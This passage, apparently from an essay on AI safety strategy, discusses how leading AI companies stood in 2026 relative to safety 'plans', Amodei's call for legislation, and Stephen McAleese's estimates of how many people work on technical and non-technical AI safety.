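In 2026 the leading companies were somewhere between plans C and D. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays, but neither used most of its lead to work on alignment, and the White House accord was too weak to count as plan B. In November Amodei, who had spent most of his career on technical work, was asking for a law that would move the United States some way toward plan B.

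Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, also seems to have grown from a quarter of the AI safety field in 2022 to almost half in 2025. Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on non-technical work. His estimates for 2025 were 600 and 500. These figures are rough and depend on which organizations he counted. We can't tell from them whether Critch got what he wanted, because they don't separate technical researchers who work on problems involving many AI systems from the rest.

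Companies can change these numbers much faster than recruiters can. Anthropic still planned to move 100 or more employees to safety and related work during its delay. That is about a sixth of McAleese's worldwide technical total, although his count covers different jobs and an earlier year. A campaigner who persuades one large company to accept a higher alignment tax may therefore add more technical researchers than a university program could train in several years.
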